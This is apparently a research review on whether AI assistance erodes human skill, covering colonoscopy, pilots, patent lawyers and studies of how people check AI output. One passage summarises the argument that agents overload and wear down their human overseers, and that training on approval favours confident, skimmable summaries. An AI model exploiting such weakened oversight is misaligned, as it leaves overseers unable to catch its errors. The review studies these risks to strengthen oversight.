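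In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he or she looked for signs of it in users' practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly in the site's contests. Users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of the average gain. Yao found no significant link among users who had also qualified for supervised elite contests that ban AI.

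Yao thinks the qualifiers used AI to practise more effectively, while many of the others let it solve the problems for them. The two habits leave similar records because both produce correct programs. But the signs of AI use are ambiguous, because a programmer who never uses AI and chooses easier problems will also get more of them right first time, and will probably improve more slowly.

Fan proposes measuring the effect properly by linking students' AI conversations, with their consent, to their results on supervised tests weeks later. If the effects of ordinary use are as small as 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, such a study would need thousands of students. The closest workplace study so far is a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues, which Yao describes. The lawyers wrote better drafts with AI, and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used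 the AI did better on that task than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either badly or well than in the comparison group. Autor and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up learning for some of the juniors and replaced it for others.

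## Do experienced workers lose skill they already had?

Most of the trials so far tested people who were learning or refreshing a skill. Experienced workers can lose a skill in two ways, through disuse or through constant assistance. If a law partner hands her routine contracts to an AI system and stops reading them, her skill will fade, just as it would if she had handed them to a junior colleague. She might instead keep reading every contract, but always with the system's underlines on the page, and get worse at reading without them. Only this second case resembles the movement experiments, in which everybody kept practising and the researchers varied the feedback. Reading more contracts should restore a skill lost through disuse but might do nothing for one weakened by constant assistance.

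### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can now analyse the video live and mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the system came on automatically on some days and was off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months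 before the system arrived and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

Before they started using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a fall as large as the one observed less than one time in a hundred. Detection fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change. These adenomas matter most for cancer, but they were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

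Lack of practice can hardly explain the fall. Of the 1,382 colonoscopies counted after the doctors began using AI, they did 648 without it, so they were still practising unaided almost half the time. This also means the study is not a clean test of constant assistance. In the movement experiments, researchers expected feedback on only half the attempts to protect skill.

If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost some ability to spot adenomas, or they may have kept the ability and searched less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues favour something closer to the second explanation, assuming that people who often have AI support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to decide without it. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but a doctor who has stopped concentrating could recover much faster than one who has forgotten what to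 look for.

### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. The detection rate is especially vulnerable to this problem because it depends on how many patients have an adenoma, which nobody knows.

Patients examined after the AI arrived were slightly younger than those examined before, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and for more than a third of patients the centres hadn't recorded the reason for the examination. That could matter, because in a Norwegian study described below, doctors found polyps about twice as often in patients under surveillance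 for earlier polyps or cancer as in patients with symptoms.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, makes a similar criticism and adds two more. It is unclear whether the patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the later period were chosen at random. The study also has no figures for withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. Doctors who hurried would have found fewer adenomas even if their skill had not declined.

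The doctors may have been under more time pressure in the later period. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through that period, which Budzyń and colleagues say freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload might have lowered detection through fatigue or lack of time. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload probably rose less than this number did. However, the patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

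The results on days with AI raise further doubts. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. The doctors' detection rate before they had any AI was 28.4%, so if nothing else had changed, it should have been about 34% with the AI on. It was 25.3%, although the drop from 28.4% could be chance. The figures fit at least two explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less thorough on all days, which would lower detection even with the AI on because it can only mark what the camera shows.

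Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because exposure to AI had already worsened the unaided work used for comparison. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors working unaided in each trial had been exposed to AI.

The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for roughly two thirds of the fall. Rates also fell most at centres that had started with high rates. Budzyń and colleagues say this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the best performers lost most, but not why the overall average fell.

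### How the profession responded

A commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". But Osmani questioned whether people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, proposed that the doctors had reallocated their skill. They argued that when a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors may put less effort into watching for them and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They saw no harm in this as long as hospitals preserved the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the study did not measure how the doctors divided their attention. If the doctors had been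 exposing more of the bowel, detection on AI days would probably also have been better than it was.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried. They cited an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. From this they inferred that endoscopists wait for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. They also pointed to sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can be hard to see, which the Polish study had left out of its detection rate.

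Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that the loss might be larger for such lesions, since finding them takes more mental effort. But they said their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to establish "whether this effect is genuine".

### Two studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) is the closest thing to such a trial, and it found no significant loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through about 5,000 colonoscopies before the endoscopists had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp that looked 5 millimetres or larger. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

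The six experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. Allowing for differences between endoscopists, the change from before the AI to after it could plausibly range from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. A fall of 6 points, the Polish figure, is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

The AI also did not improve detection by these six, so they may never have relied on it. Some endoscopists in the study found its sound signal disturbing. People who ignore an aid are unlikely to become dependent on it, so the result may not apply to experts who find their AI useful.

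Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason the Norwegian and Polish results differ. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were tested, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Such a temporary loss would have been hard to detect in the Norwegian study. The experienced endoscopists did an average of 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase, and if their skill recovered within the first 20 or 30, the loss would barely change the average for the phase.

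The seven less experienced endoscopists did better with the AI, as the trials with novices would suggest. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, and was still 36.3% after the AI was removed. The apparent lasting gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who had done the colonoscopies. The three endoscopists with the lowest starting rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average even if no one improved.

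*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a single centre in Japan for three years, with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The 53 endoscopists (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) worked both with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors had. Their detection without AI did not decline, although a loss of skill that lasts only as long as people use AI should have shown up in this study. Those who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better at finding them without it, and the others stayed about the same.

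This is the best evidence against a general loss among people who alternate between aided and unaided work, but it has weaknesses. Endoscopists may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some loss. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial in the journal that published the study, notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The editorial also wrongly states that the fall in Poland occurred especially among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were experienced.

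Differences between the patients are a problem here as well. Okumura and colleagues matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it, but doctors found 16 invasive cancers in the first group and 31 in the second. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers attribute this mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, since the AI is unlikely to make a doctor miss a large tumour. But if the patients examined without AI were sicker, they may also have had more adenomas to find, which would make unaided detection look better than it was.

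### When practice stops

The evidence that people lose skills they do not use is much stronger. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur, Bennett and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that the loss grew with time. After more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than they had at the end of training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then performed worse than about 92% of people had at the end of training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. People with decades of experience may well forget more slowly than people who have just finished training.

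Scientific American describes a 2018 study by information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used automated software, without AI, for more than a decade. When the software was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Presumably the software had been doing those tasks, so they lost the skills through disuse. The same would probably have happened if another department had taken over the work.

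Airline pilots have worked with automation longer than almost anyone, and warnings about AI often cite them. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice predicted their accuracy better than total flying experience did. In 2010, Ebbatson and colleagues had also found a link between recent hand-flying and performance. A long career therefore does not seem to preserve hand-flying skill by itself, which is part of the case for requiring recent practice.

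Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite the 2016 study as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. But long-haul pilots make few landings a month because their flights are long, so they would get little practice at landing even without an autopilot. Both studies also compared different pilots at one time instead of following the same pilots as they lost practice. They support the idea that skill depends on recent use, but they do not show that flying with an aid weakens the skill of flying without it.

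*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner and colleagues, 2014) comes closer to answering that question. In the experiment, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. They could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

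These mental tasks do not fit neatly under either cause. A pilot on an automated flight still has to know where the aircraft is, and in that sense practises with the aid on. But if he reads his position off the map, he is no longer practising working it out. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying also did worse on the mental tasks. This may be because following the flight in one's head counts as practice even when the computer is in control, or because less capable pilots daydream more. The experiment cannot settle this because it did not assign anyone to daydream.

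Recognising a failed instrument is a form of checking, unlike flying a steady approach, so the difference between the pilots' mental and manual skills matters for checking AI. An airline that tested only manual flying could conclude that automation had done little harm. Sixteen pilots are too few to establish how common the problem is, and the experiment took place well before current AI systems, but the results agree with the larger losses that Arthur and colleagues found for mental tasks.

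### Patent lawyers with an AI for three months

Unlike these studies, the three-month experiment with patent lawyers randomly assigned experienced professionals to work with or without an aid. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiment recruited 133 lawyers at 11 US law firms. Under the registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), about two thirds would get a specialised AI tool and training in how to use it, and would use it in both their daily work and the test tasks. The rest would work as usual. Experts who did not know who had used AI would grade the results.

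In *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that drafting with AI had an advantage of 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. On day 90, everyone also reviewed and corrected a patent draft without AI. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper, reports that senior lawyers who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on this task than those who had not.

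This is the opposite of deskilling, and the task was to find faults in a document. The result also bears directly on the effect of practising with an aid, because the lawyers kept drafting patents throughout. Perhaps the seniors knew enough to judge the AI's suggestions and learned from doing so. But they had also received training that the comparison group had not, and a good course on assessing patent drafts could have raised their scores even without the tool.

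Junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, showed no average gain, but this result is much less informative because only 24 of them did the unaided review, seven of them in the comparison group. With so few people, a difference would have to be around 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a substantial gain or loss. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (2026), Lichtenberg quotes Autor's warning that young professionals should beware of "the illusion of competence". That advice is sensible for anyone whose drafts improve faster than their unaided work, but this experiment provides little evidence of how many juniors need it.

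Dropouts may have skewed the results for both groups. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed everything, and if those who struggled with the AI were more likely to give up, the ones who remained would look better than the group that started. Google also paid for the experiment, supplied the tool and employed most of the researchers. Blind grading guards against favouritism in the scores, but not against the effect of dropouts. Three months is also short compared with the decade the accountants spent with their software, so the seniors' gain does not rule out a slower loss of skill.

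## Is the skill of doing the work the skill of checking it?

The patent lawyers' last task was to find faults in a document. Most of the other trials measured whether people could still do the work themselves, not how well they could check it. Many writers treat the two skills as the same. The World Economic Forum article argues that organisations should ask whether the person overseeing an AI "could still do the job without the AI". *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) builds an economic model of staffing on the stated assumption that people gain tacit judgement by practising without assistance, but the model can't test that assumption.

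### Three ways to miss an error

Suppose the lawyer approves an AI-drafted contract that lets the supplier leave at a week's notice. She may not have been following the situation. If the client agreed on three months' notice in a call she missed, legal skill alone would not tell her that the clause is wrong. She may instead have doubted the clause but dropped the doubt because the system had marked the contract as sound, which is automation bias. Or she may have known the deal and read the clause carefully, but failed to recognise a fault she would have caught five years earlier. Only in this last case has she lost skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) draws the same distinction.

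To find out whether she lacked information, someone could give her the client's terms and ask her to read the contract again. To detect automation bias, a researcher needs the judgement she makes alone as well as the one she made with the AI. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) sets out the possible combinations of initial judgement, advice and final answer, and links automation bias to the case where a person is right alone, gets wrong advice and ends up wrong. If she was wrong alone too, the advice may have made no difference. To show that she has lost skill, a researcher has to test her on new contracts with the AI off, give her all the background she needs and a good reason to try, and find that she does worse than she used to.

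Practice without the AI should help most when the failure comes from lost skill, so it matters which failure occurred. The World Economic Forum article describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system misled them, even though the information they needed was in front of them. The pilots presumably knew how to read their instruments. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review that found automation bias affects experts too, and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

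### Ability and willingness to object

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or simply by objecting more often. One who rejects every contract catches every faulty one. Researchers therefore count false alarms as well as catches, and combine the two in the sensitivity index:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of faulty cases the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases she flags. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose she catches 50% of the faulty contracts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645, her d′ is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. A reviewer who guesses flags faulty and sound contracts at the same rate, so her d′ is 0.

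Now suppose her firm tells her to object whenever she has the slightest doubt, and her false-alarm rate rises to 20%. If her d′ is still 1.645, she catches about 79% of the faulty contracts. She has learned nothing, but has become more willing to object. A colleague who also flags 20% of the sound contracts but catches only 50% of the faulty ones has a d′ of 0.84, so he is worse at telling them apart. A second number, the criterion, measures willingness:

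c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A higher c means that the reviewer needs more evidence before she objects. The firm's instruction lowers hers from 0.82 to 0.02. (Both formulas assume that the evidence for sound and for faulty cases follows bell curves of equal width.)

The adenoma detection rate measures only how often doctors find adenomas, so it can't show by itself whether the Polish doctors became worse at recognising them or less ready to act on a doubtful growth.

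Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both d′ and the criterion in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a given theme connected some of them. Some worked alone, and others had a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. People who got the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there, but their d′ was not reliably different from that of people who worked alone. Participants who knew more about such puzzles had a higher d′, but their knowledge did not predict their criterion. Benk and Miller infer that experts are just as open to the shift as novices, which is a strong conclusion to draw from lay participants in an online study. The shift was not obviously harmful, since people without advice had been very reluctant to say yes and overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

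### Giving up "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a larger change in willingness. In its last experiment, 853 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. People withheld judgement on 35% of the questions without AI, and on 1% when an AI's answer appeared automatically. These were different people, randomly assigned, so the difference doesn't reflect a change in anyone's habits over time.

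The advice was almost always wrong. The researchers had chosen details that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, was likely to make up, so that following its advice could not count as sensible delegation. People gave the right answer 27% of the time without the AI and 7% of the time with it, so the advice led some of them to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been right.

Showing the advice automatically seems to have made little difference. In the previous experiment, where people had to ask for the advice, they withheld judgement on 2% of the questions, compared with 32% without AI. Payment made somewhat more difference. When people gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, those who saw the advice automatically withheld judgement 7% of the time and were right 14% of the time. Because a small payment could change what people did with the same advice, Marcoccia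 and colleagues conclude that AI changes "willingness, not capacity".

The experiment is therefore evidence about deference, not deskilling. It also can't show how people treat an AI that is usually right, and Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested that. With a reliable AI, fewer people saying "I don't know" could be an improvement. The result is still worrying for checking, because a reviewer who doesn't admit she is unsure won't pass the case to somebody who knows more.

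### The case that checking rests on doing

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the fullest recent case that using AI wears down the abilities needed to oversee it, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They write about AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves. Someone overseeing an agent has to follow what it is doing, judge its plans and know the subject well enough to see when a step is wrong. But an agent produces more plans and actions than anyone can read, and asks for approval so often that people stop looking at what they approve. They also get less practice at the work.

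They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

This position paper has evidence on all three kinds of failure. The evidence is more direct for attention and situation awareness, for example in reports that developers feel distant from the code they must review. For lost skill, it comes partly from the Polish colonoscopy study and people's own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. That is a good reason to expect overload, but it does not show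 that people lose the ability to recognise errors.

*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, gives a more precise reason why checking work might require the skill of doing it. Some answers can be partly checked in a way that is easier than the original task. A student who can't solve 3x + 5 = 20 can still confirm that x = 5 by putting it into the equation. But she has no such check for whether an exponential curve was the right model for a growing population. According to the paper, she needs roughly the competence to build the model herself to judge that. She may need even more, since avoiding a mistake is easier than spotting one that looks right.

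The argument is convincing for the equation and plausible for the model, but it doesn't provide empirical evidence. *Ascertaining Learning* cites decades of research on automation as confirmation. That research shows that attention lapses and unused skills fade, but not that someone must be able to do the work to check it well.

Some studies in sport come closer by comparing people who can perform a movement with people who can't. Harrison, Giesel and Hesse (2023), in *Action Perception in Athletes*, showed sprinters and non-sprinters pairs of videos of an athlete and asked whether the two were identical. The sprinters were more accurate. But they also did better on videos of walking, which both groups can do, so being able to perform the movement can't fully explain their advantage. Sprinters have probably also spent more time watching people move.

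*Action Quality Assessment Model Using Specialists' Gaze Location and Kinematics Data* compared figure skating judges with skaters. The two groups scored jumps about equally well, and everyone in both had performed the jump themselves. This could mean that skating teaches people most of what they need to judge it, but the study included no judges who had never skated, so it can't show whether judges need that experience. Both groups also made larger errors on a video of some of the world's top skaters, which the researchers attribute to the skaters' reputations. If so, people who had the skill still deferred to reputation.

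In knowledge work, the closest evidence is that programmers who learned a library with AI fell furthest behind on debugging questions, but that comparison was unplanned.

### Learning to check by reviewing

The opposing view is that checking is a separate skill that people can learn by checking. Editors find faults in novels they couldn't have written. If the lawyer reviews AI drafts all day and learns which of her objections were right, she may become a better reviewer than a colleague who spends the day drafting.

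Studies of sports judges also offer some support for this. *Gaze Behavior of Referees in Sport* describes a study of 35 gymnastics judges in which those with higher judging licences judged vaults better. Judges who had performed vaults themselves looked more at the gymnasts' legs, but that alone does not show they judged better. In *Professional Experience Moderates Behavioral Performance and Sensorimotor-Related Cortical Activity*, experienced judges of aerobic gymnastics scored routines more accurately than less experienced ones. The researchers do not claim that experience caused the difference, because the groups also differed in age and poor judges may give up judging.

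A few researchers have tried to teach checking directly. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), an AI programming assistant wrote correct code and then added a bug for students to find. Students fixed about 90% of these bugs at the first attempt, a much higher share than for bugs the AI made by accident. But the planted bugs were easier, because the rest of the program already worked. The comparison shows that students will inspect and repair code when the fix is manageable, but not that they later become better at finding accidental errors.

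Other evidence suggests that checking with an AI's help may not be enough practice. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study of people who verified claims over several weeks. They were more accurate while the AI helped, but their accuracy before they got help in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined over the weeks. Another study it describes found neither a later loss of skill nor any lasting gain. The senior patent lawyers did get better at unaided review after three months with an AI, but they had kept drafting and had received training. People probably can learn to check by reviewing, but nobody has shown that reviewing alone teaches a beginner to check as well as doing the work would.

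### Can tools make up for lost skill?

A checker with good tools may need less skill. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI system flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers who examined them confirmed 263. Confirming a mistake that someone has already pointed out is easier than finding it in a long paper. But the same system found only 60% of the errors the researchers had planted in a separate test, and a person who checks only what it flags will miss the rest.

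Several tools together can do better. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. The World Economic Forum article raises the concern that a lawyer who only reviews will stop noticing omissions too. To spot one, a reader has to know what should have been there, and people might learn that from writing such documents. However, Litvak didn't count false alarms, so nobody can calculate d′ for these systems or tell how much time a person would waste on their mistakes.

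People may also have another AI do the checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of scientific papers. In some comments on claims about computer code, the scientist reports checking the claim with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, or not going through the code by hand. This may be a sensible use of time, but the scientist's assessment then adds little independent evidence.

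Simple aids have had disappointing results when people check a model that knows more than they do. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gave 192 people difficult questions and a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers first made people more accurate where the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. That is a problem because people often check this way. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US, and many said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources.

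Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people who talked with a model answered questions better than people or the model did alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations were less often right. The best strategy may have been for people to give their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accept the model's. If so, they contributed knowledge that the model lacked rather than skill at questioning it, and that advantage shrinks as models' knowledge grows.

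### When the AI is better than its checkers

The most serious objection is that the skill may not be worth preserving. If an AI outperforms experts, even a fully skilled person may catch few of its errors and overrule it wrongly more often than rightly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Where people were better than the AI, the two together beat the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people on many more tasks.

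*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The model got 68.9% right, and the majority vote of several people got 49.9%. The best way of combining the two reached 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to confirm. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

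The model was wrong on about 31% of the questions, and these people, who were not experts, had the right answer to more than a quarter of those. The difficulty was knowing when to use their answers instead of the model's. The model was often just as confident when it was wrong, and on the tests of deception its confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped them mainly when the model was right.

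An earlier study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), had more success because the AI was less accurate when it was less confident. Overall, the AI judged whether statements were factual with 87.7% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for people. But on the 280 cases where the AI was least sure, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving those cases to people raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%. A checker who is less accurate than the AI on average can therefore still be useful, if something identifies the cases where the checker is more accurate.

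In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This method doesn't need the AI's confidence. The researchers simulated it with over 41,000 existing judgements from ten datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy and faked videos. The method was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

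The simulated arrangement did worse when the AI was wrong, though, which is when a checker matters most. People who had the right answer kept it 80% of the time when they saw wrong advice from the AI. The second person in the simulation rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, partly because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too. The arrangement was better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases and people who saw its advice changed their minds too rarely, which is the opposite of automation bias. In some of the datasets, people had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, unlike the people who answered the film questions.

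In this arrangement, people check the AI by judging the case themselves, so checking and doing are the same skill. Berger and colleagues' formula shows how much of it they need. If each person is right with probability p, the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

accuracy = pa + p²(1 − a) + p(1 − p)a

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where two people outvote a wrong AI, and the third covers cases where the second person sides with the AI against a mistaken colleague. If the AI is right 90% of the time and each person is right 80% of the time, the arrangement is right 92.8% of the time, slightly better than the AI alone. If each person is right only 60% of the time, the arrangement is right 79.2% of the time, and the firm would do better using the AI alone.

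The break-even point is 75% for this AI and 87.5% for one that is right 98% of the time. It rises further if people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. So as AI gets better, human checkers need more skill to be worth having, and they have fewer errors to catch.

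## Which schedules of assistance protect the skill?

If human checkers need more skill as AI improves, firms have a reason to control when people see the AI's help and how much they see. Several proposals would only delay the help, while others would remove some of it and let some errors through. A schedule might make people less likely to follow wrong advice while using the AI, or leave them more skilled once the AI is off. These benefits are separate, and an experiment that measures one may provide no evidence of the other.

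### Attempt first, then look

Under the simplest rule, the person finishes an attempt before the AI's answer appears. The lawyer would mark up the contract herself and only then switch on the AI's underlines. The movement experiments closest to this rule compared showing people their results instantly with showing them a few seconds later. People who saw their results instantly tended to be less accurate after two days.

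Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried the rule with a simulated AI. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one with fewer. The AI suggested swaps and explained them, but it misread a quarter of the pictures. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others saw it only after making their own choice (which they could then revise), waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

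When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time. The rate was 27% for people who faced an obstacle and 49% for people with no AI, so the obstacles undid a little less than half of the harm. The different obstacles worked about equally well, so the experiment does not show that making people decide first works better than making them wait. Over all the questions, people with and without obstacles were about equally accurate (57% and 56%), which implies that the obstacles made people slightly worse when the AI was right.

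Buçinca and colleagues did not test participants later without the AI, so their result concerns automation bias rather than skill. They also found that people who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A firm that chooses software based on what users say they like may therefore choose badly. The main drawback of attempting the task first is that it takes longer, because the person does the whole job before getting any help.

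### State a judgement and a confidence

In a stricter version, the person writes down a verdict and her confidence in it, such as "faulty, 70%", before the AI's answer appears. She then can't persuade herself that she had seen the fault all along.

The evidence that this builds skill is limited. When students moved a slide and guessed their own error before seeing it, guessing helped in two experiments but not in two others. No trial with an AI seems to have separated the effect of stating confidence from the effect of making an attempt.

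A better reason for the lawyer to record her doubt before she sees the AI's answer is that the firm then has a record of it, whether or not recording it helps her learn. In the experiment on film details, people almost stopped admitting that they didn't know once they saw an AI's answer. With her doubts already recorded, the firm can send the doubtful contracts to somebody else. Recording them takes a few seconds per contract, on top of the time for the attempt itself.

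### Delay or batch the feedback

The AI could also hold its comments until the person has finished a document or a day's work. In the slide experiments, students who received their results in batches of fifteen were more accurate two days later than students who received them one at a time, but studies of mental tasks have had mixed findings.

A delay is useful only if people use it to judge their own work. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) describes an AI that follows a person's reasoning and decides at each step whether to intervene. Such an AI could give the person a fair chance to notice a mistake, as the patient spreadsheet tutor did, instead of waiting a fixed time.

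Delaying feedback does more harm when errors can spread in the meantime. A programmer who builds all afternoon on a faulty function may have to redo the afternoon's work. Waiting does less harm in code review, since nobody uses the code until the reviewer has approved it.

### Fade the help as skill grows

Fading means giving a lot of help at first and less as the person improves, which fits the challenge-point account. In two movement experiments from the 1990s, one with feedback and one with physical guidance, people whose help faded did better later than people who kept getting it. In mental work, the nearest evidence is that worked solutions help beginners most and lose their advantage as people improve. No one has yet tested whether an AI that fades its help leaves people more skilled than one that doesn't.

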